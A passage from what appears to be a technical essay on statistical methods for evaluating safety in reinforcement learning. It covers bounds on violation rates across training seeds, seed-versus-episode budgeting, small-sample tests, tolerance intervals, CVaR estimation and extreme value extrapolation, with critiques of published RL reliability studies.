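For cases in between we need a model, and the usual choice is to let p_i follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The number of violations by one policy in m episodes then follows a beta-binomial distribution, with μ = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). One policy has a clean record with probability

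$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}.$$

We raise this to the power S, set it equal to 0.05 and solve for μ at a chosen ρ. For the running example, this gives:

| Intraclass correlation | Upper bound on the method's average rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 45% |

A clean test contains no information about ρ, because all five policies have an observed rate of zero whether they really are identical or the team has missed the bad ones. The value of ρ has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier experiments with similar methods, and a careful team would report the bound for several values.

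The bound also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of violation rates across policies. Under the beta distribution, many policies have tiny but nonzero rates, whereas in the mixture example most have a rate of exactly zero. If we fix ρ at the mixture's true value of 0.009, the beta-binomial bound works well for five seeds with 1,000 clean episodes each, giving 0.24% when the true average is 0.1%. After about 25,000 clean episodes each, the bound falls below the true average.

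Kaur advises against dividing the number of episodes by the design effect and putting the resulting effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula. The formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and the effective sample size is usually neither a whole number nor a count of actual trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound on the actual counts alongside a bound that models the grouping, from either the beta-binomial or generalised estimating equations (a regression method for grouped data). Generalised estimating equations are a doubtful choice with five seeds. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a tutorial for medical researchers, advises caution in using them when there are few groups.

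Survey statisticians do use the shortcut. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed it for surveys that find very few cases. In their limited simulations, it had better coverage than the alternatives they tried. If we knew that ρ was 0.1, the shortcut would reduce 500 episodes to an effective 46 and give a bound of 6.3%, more cautious than the beta-binomial's 2.6%.

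The shortcut fails when there are no violations, which is just the case that matters here. Statisticians at the US Government Accountability Office explain why. As Ashley, Lee and Barden, in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, point out, the effective sample size is calculated from the data as

$$n^*=\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat p)}\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{t_d}\right)^2,$$

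where the last factor is a penalty for having few groups. With five seeds the penalty would cut the effective sample size roughly in half. But if p̂ is zero, the first fraction is 0/0 and the formula is undefined. The convention is then to use the full sample size, as if there were no grouping, so both corrections disappear.

Ashley and colleagues quote an example from Graubard and Korn in which a population consists of groups of 100, and in 10% of the groups every member is a positive case. A survey of ten whole groups finds no cases 35% of the time. Treating the 1,000 members as independent then gives an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%. If the groups are seeds and the members are episodes, the example describes a method that produces a policy that violates safety in every episode on 10% of seeds.

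### Dividing a budget between seeds and episodes

More seeds and more episodes both cost money. Let training one seed cost c_s and testing one episode cost c_e. A budget B then pays for S = B/(c_s + m c_e) seeds. Putting this into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{B}\,(c_s+m\,c_e)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

When we multiply out the brackets, only two terms depend on m. The term m c_e ρ grows with m, and the term c_s(1 − ρ)/m shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

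$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_e}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

The best number of episodes per seed is therefore higher when training is expensive and lower when seeds differ a lot. The total budget does not appear in the formula, so a team with more money should train more seeds and test each one for the same number of episodes.

Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps and tested it on 128 episodes. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and every step takes the same compute, training took as much compute as 500,000 episodes. With that ratio, the formula gives an optimum of about 7,400 test episodes per seed for the mixture example. Running them would add only 1.5% to the compute used for training, and ten seeds tested this way would estimate the average violation rate as precisely as 18 seeds tested on 128 episodes each. Long tests are harder to justify on a physical robot,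 where testing is slow and someone has to reset the scene. If training took only as much work as 100 test episodes, the optimum would be about 105 episodes per seed.

Adding test episodes helps more when measuring rare violations than when measuring reward. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) split the variation in reward into seed and episode parts in the same way, for ten training runs tested on ten episodes each, and concluded that going to 100 episodes would bring only minor gains. But reward varies a lot between runs, while whether a rare violation appears in one policy's test is mostly luck. In the mixture example, going from ten episodes per seed to 100 cuts the variance by 83%. The seed and episode parts become equal at (1 − ρ)/ρ, or 110 episodes per seed, and beyond that extra episodes soon add little.

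Reveron-Fonseca found both patterns in one experiment. Detecting a five-point difference in success rate between the two networks took 43 seeds per network with one round of testing and 36 with three, so extra testing helped only a little. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task, testing noise accounted for 76% of the variation, and three rounds of testing halved the number of seeds required.

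Testing every policy on the same set of situations adds another source of error, which more seeds and repetitions cannot remove. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the choice of map was the largest single source of variation in final success. Estimating the gap between the networks to within five points took 21 seeds for a claim about a fixed set of 64 maps, but 178 seeds for a claim meant to cover new maps. Testing on more maps is easier than adding that many seeds. In the running example, this means generating a new arrangement of obstacles for each episode.

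### If only one policy will be deployed

A company that plans to deploy a single policy should still care about other seeds if its test of that policy is short, because the chance that the policy is unsafe depends partly on how often the method produces unsafe policies. Suppose 10% of a method's seeds produce policies with a 1% violation rate and the rest produce policies that never commit violations. A policy that has completed 100 clean episodes then has a 4% chance of being a bad one. If half of the seeds are bad, the chance is 27%. The company has to test other seeds to learn which kind of method it has. After 1,000 clean episodes, the chance is below 0.01% in both cases, and the company can ignore the difference.

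The company could also make the test part of the method by training a policy, running 300 episodes, and starting again with a new seed if any episode has a violation. In the mixture example, this lowers the share of bad policies from 10% of those trained to 0.5% of those accepted. This is a good way to handle an unreliable training method if the company repeats the test every time it retrains, but it does not justify publishing the training method alone as safe.

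In the two-level model, a single seed contains no information about the seed part of the variance, however stable the results within the run are. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, makes a different argument for using one seed. It reports a single-seed measurement with an error of about two percentage points and argues that one seed is enough when results within the run are stable, for example across prompts and settings. But that stability only tells us about the episode part of the variance. If five hundred prompts all give similar results, we may just have measured one policy very well.

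The guide applies its rule narrowly. It accepts a single seed for a quantity averaged over many prompts within one model, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy from training, on the grounds that differences between seeds would probably dominate. This is close to the distinction between a claim about one policy and a claim about a training method. A claim that a training method produces a low violation rate is like the claim about accuracy, so one seed is not enough to support it.

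### Comparing two methods

The rival method in the running example touched an obstacle twice in 500 episodes. Those violations came from at most two of its five policies, so if we count seeds instead of episodes, the comparison is one or two unsafe seeds against none.

Fisher's exact test is suited to such small counts. Holding the total number of unsafe seeds fixed, it calculates the probability that a random division of the seeds between the two methods would be at least as lopsided as the observed one. With three seeds per method, the most extreme result is three unsafe seeds against none. There are 20 ways to divide six seeds into two groups of three, and two of them put all the unsafe seeds in one group. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, so the difference can never be significant at the 5% level on this test, however many episodes the researchers run.

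With five seeds per method, four unsafe seeds for one method and none for the other give a p-value of 4.8%, which is just significant at the 5% level. Three against none gives 17%, two against none, as in the running example, gives 44%, and one against none gives 100%. If one of the new method's seeds is unsafe, all five of the other method's seeds must be unsafe for the difference to be significant.

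These requirements leave small experiments with little power. If each of the rival's seeds has a 50% chance of being unsafe and the new method's seeds are never unsafe, an experiment with five seeds per method has only a 19% chance of finding a significant difference. With ten seeds per method, five unsafe seeds against none is enough for significance, and the power rises to 62%. If the rival's seeds each have only a 10% chance of being unsafe, researchers need 78 seeds per method for 80% power.

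Other tests that treat the seed as the unit have similar limits. Reveron-Fonseca trained both networks on the same seeds and compared the pairs with a test that flips the sign of each difference in every possible combination. With n pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. That is 6.3% for five pairs, so the test needs at least six to reach significance at the 5% level. When bad seeds are rare, most pairs consist of two safe policies and do not help lower the p-value.

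Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* describes a simple solution, which is to reduce each clinic to one number and compare those numbers with a t-test. This controls false positives with as few as six clinics, but it works less well for rare violations. Each number is the log of the odds, which is undefined for a group with no events, so the analyst adds half an event and half a non-event to every group. If nearly all policies have no recorded violations, nearly all of them get the same artificial number, which leaves almost no variation for the t-test to use.

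Counting unsafe seeds has its own drawback, because it turns each seed's violation rate into a yes-or-no verdict. Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with new random numbers, and the verdict on whether the agent had learned the task changed for 8 of the 30 runs of the more capable network. Detecting a ten-point difference took 11 seeds using success rates and 93 using verdicts. Safety verdicts can be just as unstable. If we test a policy with a 1% violation rate twice, on 100 episodes each time, the two tests disagree about whether it has a clean record 46% of the time. Longer tests make this disagreement rare, which is another reason to run many episodes when training is expensive.

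### Tolerance intervals

Someone who plans to train one more policy may care less about the method's average than about the range in which the new policy's result will probably fall. A tolerance interval gives such a range. A 90% tolerance interval at 95% confidence is computed so that, in 95% of repeated studies, it contains at least 90% of all the runs the method could produce.

Patterson and colleagues contrast the tolerance interval with a confidence interval for the mean. With more runs, the confidence interval shrinks towards a single point because we learn the mean more precisely, while the tolerance interval settles at the true spread of the runs. When they trained DQN 1,000 times on the Mountain Car task, most agents earned a return near −450 and some earned about −250. The mean was around −425, and a narrow interval around it would be little help in predicting the next run's return.

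The simplest tolerance intervals assume nothing about the shape of the distribution and use results from the observed runs as their limits. For safety we usually need only an upper limit, such as the highest violation rate among n seeds. If that limit covers less than a fraction β of all seeds, all n seeds came from the covered part, which has probability at most βⁿ. For 95% confidence, βⁿ must be 5% or less. A two-sided interval from the lowest result to the highest needs more runs because it can leave out seeds at both ends.

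| Share of all runs covered | Runs for an upper limit | Runs for a two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Patterson and colleagues used 50 runs for their 90% interval, which is enough. Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, used 30. They trained DQN on Mountain Car and found that runs were more alike when training reused past experience more often, as shown by narrower 90% tolerance intervals. But direct calculation shows that with 30 runs, even an interval from the worst run to the best covers 90% of runs with only 82% confidence, not the 95% they state. The difference they found may well be real.

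A team needs fewer runs if it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but this is a poor assumption for a method that usually works and occasionally fails disastrously. A handful of good runs would give a narrow curve with no sign of those failures.

Without such an assumption, five seeds support 95% confidence only that at least 55% of future seeds will score no higher than the highest of the five. Tetteh and Fleming's five Walker2d policies had worst-10% costs of up to 28.3. At that confidence level, at least 55% of new policies trained with the same method would score 28.3 or lower in the same test, but the data put no upper limit on the scores of the rest.

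## Estimating the worst cases from small samples

The worst-10% costs that Tetteh and Fleming reported for their Walker2d policies are CVaRs. They tested each policy for 100 episodes, so each figure is an average over only ten episodes. A smaller tail would contain even fewer episodes, and the estimate can then be badly wrong with no visible sign of the error.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk, or VaR, is the cost that at most a stated fraction of episodes exceed. CVaR is the average cost over that worst fraction. If C is the cost of an episode and α is the tail fraction, such as 0.01 for the worst 1%, then

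$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{x: P(C>x)\le\alpha\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_\gamma(C)\,d\gamma .$$

Notation varies between papers. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, train policies to limit financial losses and write the worst 1% as α = 0.99. Chan and colleagues measure reward, so they use the lower tail, where the worst results are.

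Many papers use a shorter definition, the average cost of all episodes at or above the VaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that this matches the integral when the cost has a continuous distribution. Safety costs often don't have a continuous distribution, because many episodes cost exactly zero. Suppose an episode costs 100 with probability 0.005 and otherwise costs nothing. Half of the worst 1% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the CVaR is 50. But the VaR is zero, so the shorter definition averages every episode and gives the overall mean of 0.5. Averaging only the episodes strictly above the VaR gives 100, which is also wrong.

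### What 100 episodes show

The usual estimate is the average of the worst αn of the n observed costs. With 100 episodes and α = 1%, this is the cost of the single worst episode. In the example above, the estimate is therefore 0 if no costly episode occurs, which happens 61% of the time, and 100 otherwise. It never equals the true value of 50, and over many repeated tests it averages 39, which understates the risk.

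More episodes help, but slowly.

| Episodes | Episodes in the worst 1% | Middle 90% of estimates (true value 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 to 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 to 90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 39 to 62 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 46 to 54 |

Once the tail contains a reasonable number of episodes, ten times as many episodes make the range about three times narrower.

The team in the running example has 100 episodes per policy, so it can estimate the average cost of the worst tenth from ten episodes. If the costs follow an exponential distribution, a smooth curve with a moderate tail, the standard error is about 13% of the true value, which is good enough for many purposes. The worst thousandth of 100 episodes is only a tenth of an episode, so the estimate is just the largest cost in the test. The team would report that same number for the worst 1%, the worst 0.1% and the worst 0.01%. There is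 a 90% chance that the test contains no episode from the worst thousandth.

### Worst episodes or worst seeds

A CVaR can describe the worst episodes of one policy, the worst policies a method produces, or the worst episodes pooled over all its policies. These are different quantities, and which one we get depends on the order of averaging. The table compares two methods with the same mean cost, assuming unlimited seeds and episodes. Every policy from method A incurs a cost of 100 in 0.5% of its episodes. Nine in ten policies from method B never incur a cost, and the tenth incurs a cost of 100 in 5% of its episodes.

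| Quantity | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst 1% of all episodes, pooled | 50 | 50 |
| Worst 1% of each policy's episodes, averaged over policies | 50 | 10 |
| Worst 10% of policies, ranked by mean cost | 0.5 | 5 |

Averaging within each seed first makes method A look harmless, because every policy has the same low mean and averaging hides the worst episodes. In general, at the same tail fraction, the CVaR of per-seed averages cannot exceed the CVaR of the pooled episodes. But the pooled CVaR doesn't distinguish the two methods.

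So a study should specify which tail it measures. If it has the data, it should report the CVaR of each policy's episodes separately and how those values vary across seeds.

### Bounds and the cost ceiling

An upper confidence bound on CVaR requires a limit on the cost of an episode, which the bound on a violation rate did not. Suppose one episode in 1,000 has a cost of a million. A 100-episode test has a 90% chance of missing such episodes, but they make the CVaR of the worst 1% at least 100,000. If their cost were a billion instead, a test that missed them would produce the same data. Without a limit on cost, no finite number of clean episodes can rule out an arbitrarily large CVaR.

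Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that for bounded costs the chance of a large estimation error falls exponentially as the sample grows. Brown's upper bound requires a continuous cost with both a lower and an upper limit, so it does not strictly apply to a test in which most episodes cost exactly zero. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived new bounds that were usually much tighter than Brown's in experiments. They stated that their upper bound did not depend on the cost's upper limit, but Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The bound does require an upper limit on the cost, though not a lower one.

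The ceiling enters such a bound in a simple way. With n independent episodes and confidence 1 − δ, the true share of episodes above any given cost exceeds the observed share by at most

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and this holds for all costs at once. To be safe, we assume that a share ε of episodes, which we may simply have missed, all cost the maximum b. If every observed cost is zero, the CVaR of the worst α is then at most bε/α, or b if ε is larger than α. For 100 episodes at 95% confidence, ε is 12%. That is more than a tenth, so the bound on the worst tenth is the ceiling itself, and we have learned nothing.

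When nearly all costs are zero, we can do much better by first bounding how often any cost occurs. After n episodes with no cost, the rule of three puts that probability at no more than 3/n, so the CVaR is at most 3b/(nα). In the speed-limit tasks described earlier, an episode can cost at most 1,000 and the budget is 25. We calculate the number of zero-cost episodes needed to show that the CVaR is within that budget:

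| Tail | Using ε | Using the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 240,000 | 1,200 |
| Worst 1% | 24 million | 12,000 |
| Worst 0.1% | 2.4 billion | 120,000 |

The general method needs many more episodes because it has to cover every possible distribution of costs. When the tail becomes ten times smaller, it needs 100 times as many episodes, while the second method needs ten times as many. Thomas describes a similar contrast between the two published upper bounds. The width of the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound grows as 1/α and that of Brown's as 1/√α, so Brown's works better for very small tails.

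*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) helps explain why the two columns differ so much. For costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it gives an inequality whose main error term depends on the true CVaR instead of the full range of costs. Estimation is therefore easier when even the bad episodes have costs well below the maximum. We can't compute a bound directly from this inequality because evaluating it requires the true CVaR. The sample size enters only as αn, the expected number of episodes in the tail, which is a better guide than n to how much information a study has about the tail.

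Some costs, such as a repair bill, have no natural ceiling, so the analyst has to assume something else about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives bounds for costs whose tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with a known spread. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavier tails. It assumes that a moment of the cost, such as its mean square, stays below a known limit, and uses an estimate that truncates extreme values. A small test can do little to check either assumption, because both concern the part of the distribution it hasn't sampled.

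Differences between the test and deployment distort estimates of the tail more than other estimates. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one variable using samples of another, provided that their distributions differ by a limited amount. The two variables could be the cost of an episode in a simulator and on a real robot. Suppose the simulator might understate the share of episodes above some cost by up to one percentage point. By the argument above, that missing 1% could all have the maximum cost, so the bound on the worst 1% equals that maximum, no matter how many episodes are simulated.

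### Extrapolating beyond the data

Extreme value theory uses moderately bad episodes to estimate how likely very bad ones are, even when few or none have been observed. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a high cost u and looks only at the episodes above it. Under fairly broad conditions, as u rises, the distribution of the excess C − u approaches a generalised Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape ξ. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive, exponential if ξ is zero, and stops at a maximum if ξ is negative.

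The analyst estimates σ and ξ from the excesses and puts them into a formula for the CVaR. In the version that Pérez Mendoza and Godin use, rewritten for a tail fraction α,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],\qquad s=\frac{P(C>u)}{\alpha}.$$

When ξ is zero, the fraction in the brackets becomes ln s. The formula requires u to be below the VaR. It also requires ξ to be below 1, because otherwise the average of the tail is infinite.

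Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes have a cost above 20, exceeding it by 10 on average, and we want the CVaR of the worst 0.1%. Only one observed episode falls in that tail. With ξ = 0, the formula gives 69. If we keep the average excess at 10, it gives 104 with ξ = 0.3 and 53 with ξ = −0.3. Fifty excesses can barely distinguish these cases, because the standard error of ξ is about 0.14 when the true value is zero. The extrapolation gives a usable estimate, but even if the model is right, the plausible values span about a factor of two.

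A higher threshold makes the Pareto curve more likely to fit the excesses but leaves fewer of them for estimating its shape. Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests and use the ordinary CVaR estimate if no threshold passes. They point out that passing does not prove that the excesses follow the Pareto distribution. With few excesses, a test has little power to reject a wrong curve.

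Constrained reinforcement learning has begun to use these methods in training. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a Pareto tail to episode costs and constrain a high quantile instead of the mean. They warn that a few extreme values can strongly influence the fit, and they reduce the resulting variance by reusing reweighted samples from earlier policies. Their threshold is the average cost, which leaves many excesses to fit but is far below the high thresholds that the theory describes. The fit may be acceptable for steering a policy during training, but it would need separate support as evidence of safety, ideally from a test long enough to include episodes from the tail.

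The more serious problem is that a test may miss an entire kind of failure. Suppose the costs in the example above come from a robot brushing against obstacles, and ξ is zero. In one episode out of 5,000, a sensor also fails and the robot runs up a cost of 1,000. There is an 82% chance that 1,000 test episodes include no sensor failure. In that case the Pareto curve fits well and puts the CVaR of the worst 0.1% at about 69, when the true value is about 257. A better fit would not help, because the costs of brushing against obstacles contain no information about the sensor. Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour face the same difficulty. A bound based on a ceiling covers the sensor failure because it counts whatever the test missed at the maximum cost, but with 1,000 episodes the bound equals the ceiling.

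### The reliability measures of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues built CVaR into a standard set of reliability measures for reinforcement learning. They measure dispersion and risk over time within a training run, between training runs, and between rollouts (test runs) of a fixed policy. They measure dispersion with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which ignores both tails. For risk, they use CVaR. Within a training run, they apply it to both sudden drops in reward and the total fall from an earlier peak.

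Two of these measures correspond to the tails discussed above. "Risk across rollouts" is the average reward in the worst rollouts of one policy. "Risk across runs" is the average final performance of the worst training runs. Chan and colleagues define performance as a mean or median reward, so this second measure averages within each seed first. It will detect a run that failed to learn, but it can miss a policy that usually does well and occasionally crashes.

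They trained five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per task, and tested each final policy on 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps. They also analysed existing data from four algorithms on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. SAC and TD3, the two that ranked poorly on reliability after training, had the best median performance on the robot tasks. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

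These comparisons use average ranks over many tasks, so the Atari ranking draws on 300 runs per algorithm. On a single task with five runs, the same measures depend on only one or two runs. The risk across runs is the worst run's result for any tail fraction up to 20%. The interquartile range is, by the usual convention, the gap between the second-best and second-worst runs, so it ignores the worst run. The worst of five runs is also a poor estimate of the worst 5% of seeds, because there is only a 23% chance that any of the five comes from that group.

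Confidence intervals don't solve this problem. Chan and colleagues compute them by bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets of runs from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure for each set. With five runs, 67% of these sets contain the worst run and none contains anything worse, so the interval can't extend beyond the worst observed result. If all five policies have a clean record, as in the running example, both ends of the interval for risk are zero.

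Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning software, provides public code for the measures. The code sets the tail fraction to 5% by default and warns users who supply fewer than ten runs. Ten is still too few for that setting, because the worst 5% is a single run until a study has more than 20.

### Later studies that use these measures

*A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025) applied the measures to chip design, web navigation and a walking robot, with ten seeds and 100 rollouts. On one walking task, the average returns of PPO and SAC had overlapping error bars, but SAC did 3.7 times better in the worst rollouts. During training, however, PPO had about half SAC's risk of sudden or lasting drops. SAC had ranked poorly in the earlier robot experiments, so its good result after training here supports the advice of Chan and colleagues to check reliability on the task of interest.

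*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added the measures to its own scores for epidemic-control policies. The rankings with and without them were very similar, which the article presents as a reason for more confidence. But the combined ranking includes the original scores, so some of the agreement comes from that overlap.

Agent benchmarks have adopted similar measures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) estimates the "deployment floor" as the lowest score over the tested seeds, and also reports the CVaR of the worst 20%. The seeds in this case set the adversary's behaviour, not the training. With five runs, the worst 20% is a single run, so the two measures are equal. The lowest score tends to fall as a study adds seeds, so the same agent will usually look worse in a more thorough study.

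The order of averaging has also caused trouble in practice. *Less is more?* (2025), a study of agents that defend computer networks, averaged the training curves of 25 runs and then measured the fluctuations in the average curve. If the runs fluctuate independently, averaging shrinks the fluctuations about fivefold, so training looks much steadier than it was in any single run. The follow-up, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), measures the fluctuations in each run first and then averages those measurements.

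Bates and colleagues trained each agent with 25 seeds and tested every policy on 1,000 episodes. They scored each policy by the number of compromised machines, so lower is better, and also reported the worst 5%. They say the worst 5% is taken from each policy's test episodes, which would be 50 episodes per policy. But their formula uses average returns, and if those are the averages of the 25 runs, the worst 5% is little more than one run.

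The paper's main conclusion is that sparse rewards, which the agent receives only in a few clearly good or bad situations, produce better and less risky defenders than the usual detailed ones. In a simple network simulator, the averages and the tails both support this. In MiniCAGE, a more realistic company network, only the averages do. The sparse reward with the best average score averaged 1.29 compromised machines, against 1.41 for the default reward, but its tail score was worse, at 3.11 against 2.02. A defender who cares most about bad days might prefer the default. The published intervals cover only the averages, so it is hard to tell how reliable the reversal in the tails is.

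The same study shows how much a single seed can matter. In a simulated network of 50 machines where the defender moves first, the best possible score is zero. With one of the sparse rewards, 24 of the 25 runs reached zero, but the average over all 25 was 0.81, so the remaining run must have left about 20 machines compromised on average. A study that trained only five of those seeds, chosen at random, would have missed that run 80% of the time and reported a perfect average score.

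## What repeated training runs reveal

Most of the bad seeds in the examples so far were hypothetical. To learn how often a real method produces a bad run, researchers have to train it many times, changing only the seed. Several teams have done this, mainly to find out how many runs they need to compare average scores. Their experiments are good evidence that runs differ a lot, but weaker evidence about rare violations, because most measured reward or accuracy instead of safety.

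### Identical code, different results

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO, a standard algorithm, ten times on a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016.

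I would not take that p-value literally, because it is an average of tests along the whole learning curve. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a test that compared the observed split with all the others could never give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.8%. A single split also shows only that such a result can happen, not how often.

The two "algorithms" in Colas and colleagues' five-seed comparison, described earlier, were the same code for an algorithm called DDPG. Even so, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave p = 0.031. To estimate the false-positive rate, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 DDPG runs and counted how often a test found a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test was wrong slightly more than the intended 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test was wrong about 10% of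 the time.

They recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap, which they advise against using with fewer than 20 runs, and a significance threshold stricter than 5%. They also recommend correcting for the number of comparisons, which can be large. Comparing every pair of eight methods on each of eight tasks takes 224 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, we would still expect about 11 of these to be significant at the 5% level.

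Henderson and colleagues also noticed that some papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best of several. Reporting only the best runs exaggerates performance and leaves out the worst runs, which are the ones that matter in a safety study.

### How many runs an average needs

Colas and colleagues show how to use a power calculation to choose the number of seeds. They compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five seeds each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1, which is not significant. They calculated that if the gap was real, the test had a 51% chance of missing it with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten. When they repeated the comparison with ten seeds, p was 0.0037.

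The calculation needs an estimate of how much runs vary, and small pilot studies often estimate this poorly. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, so the team plans for seven seeds when it needs 17. Errors of that size are not unusual. Colas and colleagues suggest at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more seeds in the main study than the calculation gives. Occasional disastrous runs make the problem worse, since a pilot that includes none of them will underestimate the variation by much more than 40%.

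In the PuddleWorld experiment described earlier, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly, and one set of ten runs included none of them. Patterson and colleagues computed several kinds of interval from those ten runs, and four missed the true average, which they had estimated from 250 runs. An interval based on Bernstein's inequality, which assumes very little about the distribution, did contain the true average. But it was so wide that they needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. In this example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average.

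A short episode limit can also hide bad runs. Patterson and colleagues trained an algorithm called EQRC on the Mountain Car task and ended episodes after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made average performance look better and runs look more alike, because a stuck agent could not lose many points before the episode ended. A short limit could also make a safety cost that builds up over time look lower and more similar across runs.

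### Twenty seeds on eight safety tasks

CRAX applied this kind of experiment to tasks with safety costs. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and one unconstrained method on eight tasks, using 20 seeds for each method on each task, a total of 1,280 runs. They computed 95% confidence intervals for the average final score and measured how the half-width, the distance from the average to either end, changed as they added seeds. They expressed the half-width as a percentage of the average and combined the results across methods for both reward and cost.

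The half-width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Tomilin and colleagues concluded that using more than five seeds helps little on most tasks, and they used ten in their main results.

Much of this narrowing could come from the formula for the interval. The paper does not give one, but the usual choice is the t interval, whose half-width is

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

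where n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation between runs, and the multiplier t allows for the uncertainty in s. The multiplier is 12.7 for two seeds, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five. If s stays the same, going from two seeds to five therefore shrinks the interval about sevenfold, whatever the method or the task. The table shows what s would have to be to produce the published widths.

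| Seeds | Published half-width | Half-width of a t interval | Implied s, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 9.0 × s | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 2.5 × s | 16% |
| 5 | 22% | 1.2 × s | 18% |

On this reading, the runs looked more varied as the number of seeds grew, and the interval narrowed only because the formula's adjustment for sample size outweighed the extra variation. Small samples tend to underestimate s even when scores follow a bell curve, but that explains only part of the increase. If Tomilin and colleagues instead used a fixed multiplier of 1.96, s must have fallen from 65% to 25% as they added seeds, which seems less likely. The sharp improvement up to five seeds is therefore poor evidence that five seeds are enough to show how a method behaves.

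One task also has a large influence on the 90% figure. On Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet off the ground, the half-width with two seeds was 382%. If the 90% is a simple average over the eight tasks, the other seven averaged 48%.

The results beyond five seeds are more informative about failures. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was about 30% with both 10 and 20 seeds. Doubling the seeds should have cut it by about a third under either formula, so the later runs must have varied more than the earlier ones. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy.

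On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar scores. If scores followed a bell curve, this would happen about 3.5% of the time for a single method's score, and much less often for an average over eight methods. It happened on two of the eight tasks, which suggests that the scores do not follow a bell curve and that a few runs are very different from the rest. A team that stopped at three seeds could not have learned this from its interval.

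### Why a precise average is not enough

The advice about five seeds concerns how precisely we know a method's average score. Suppose nine in ten of a method's policies have an average cost of about 10 and the tenth has an average cost of 100, so the method's average is 19. In 59% of five-seed studies, no bad policy appears, and the team reports a narrow interval around 10 that excludes the true average. More seeds would correct the interval. But the method would still count as safe because 19 is under the budget of 25, even though one policy in ten has an average cost of four times that budget.

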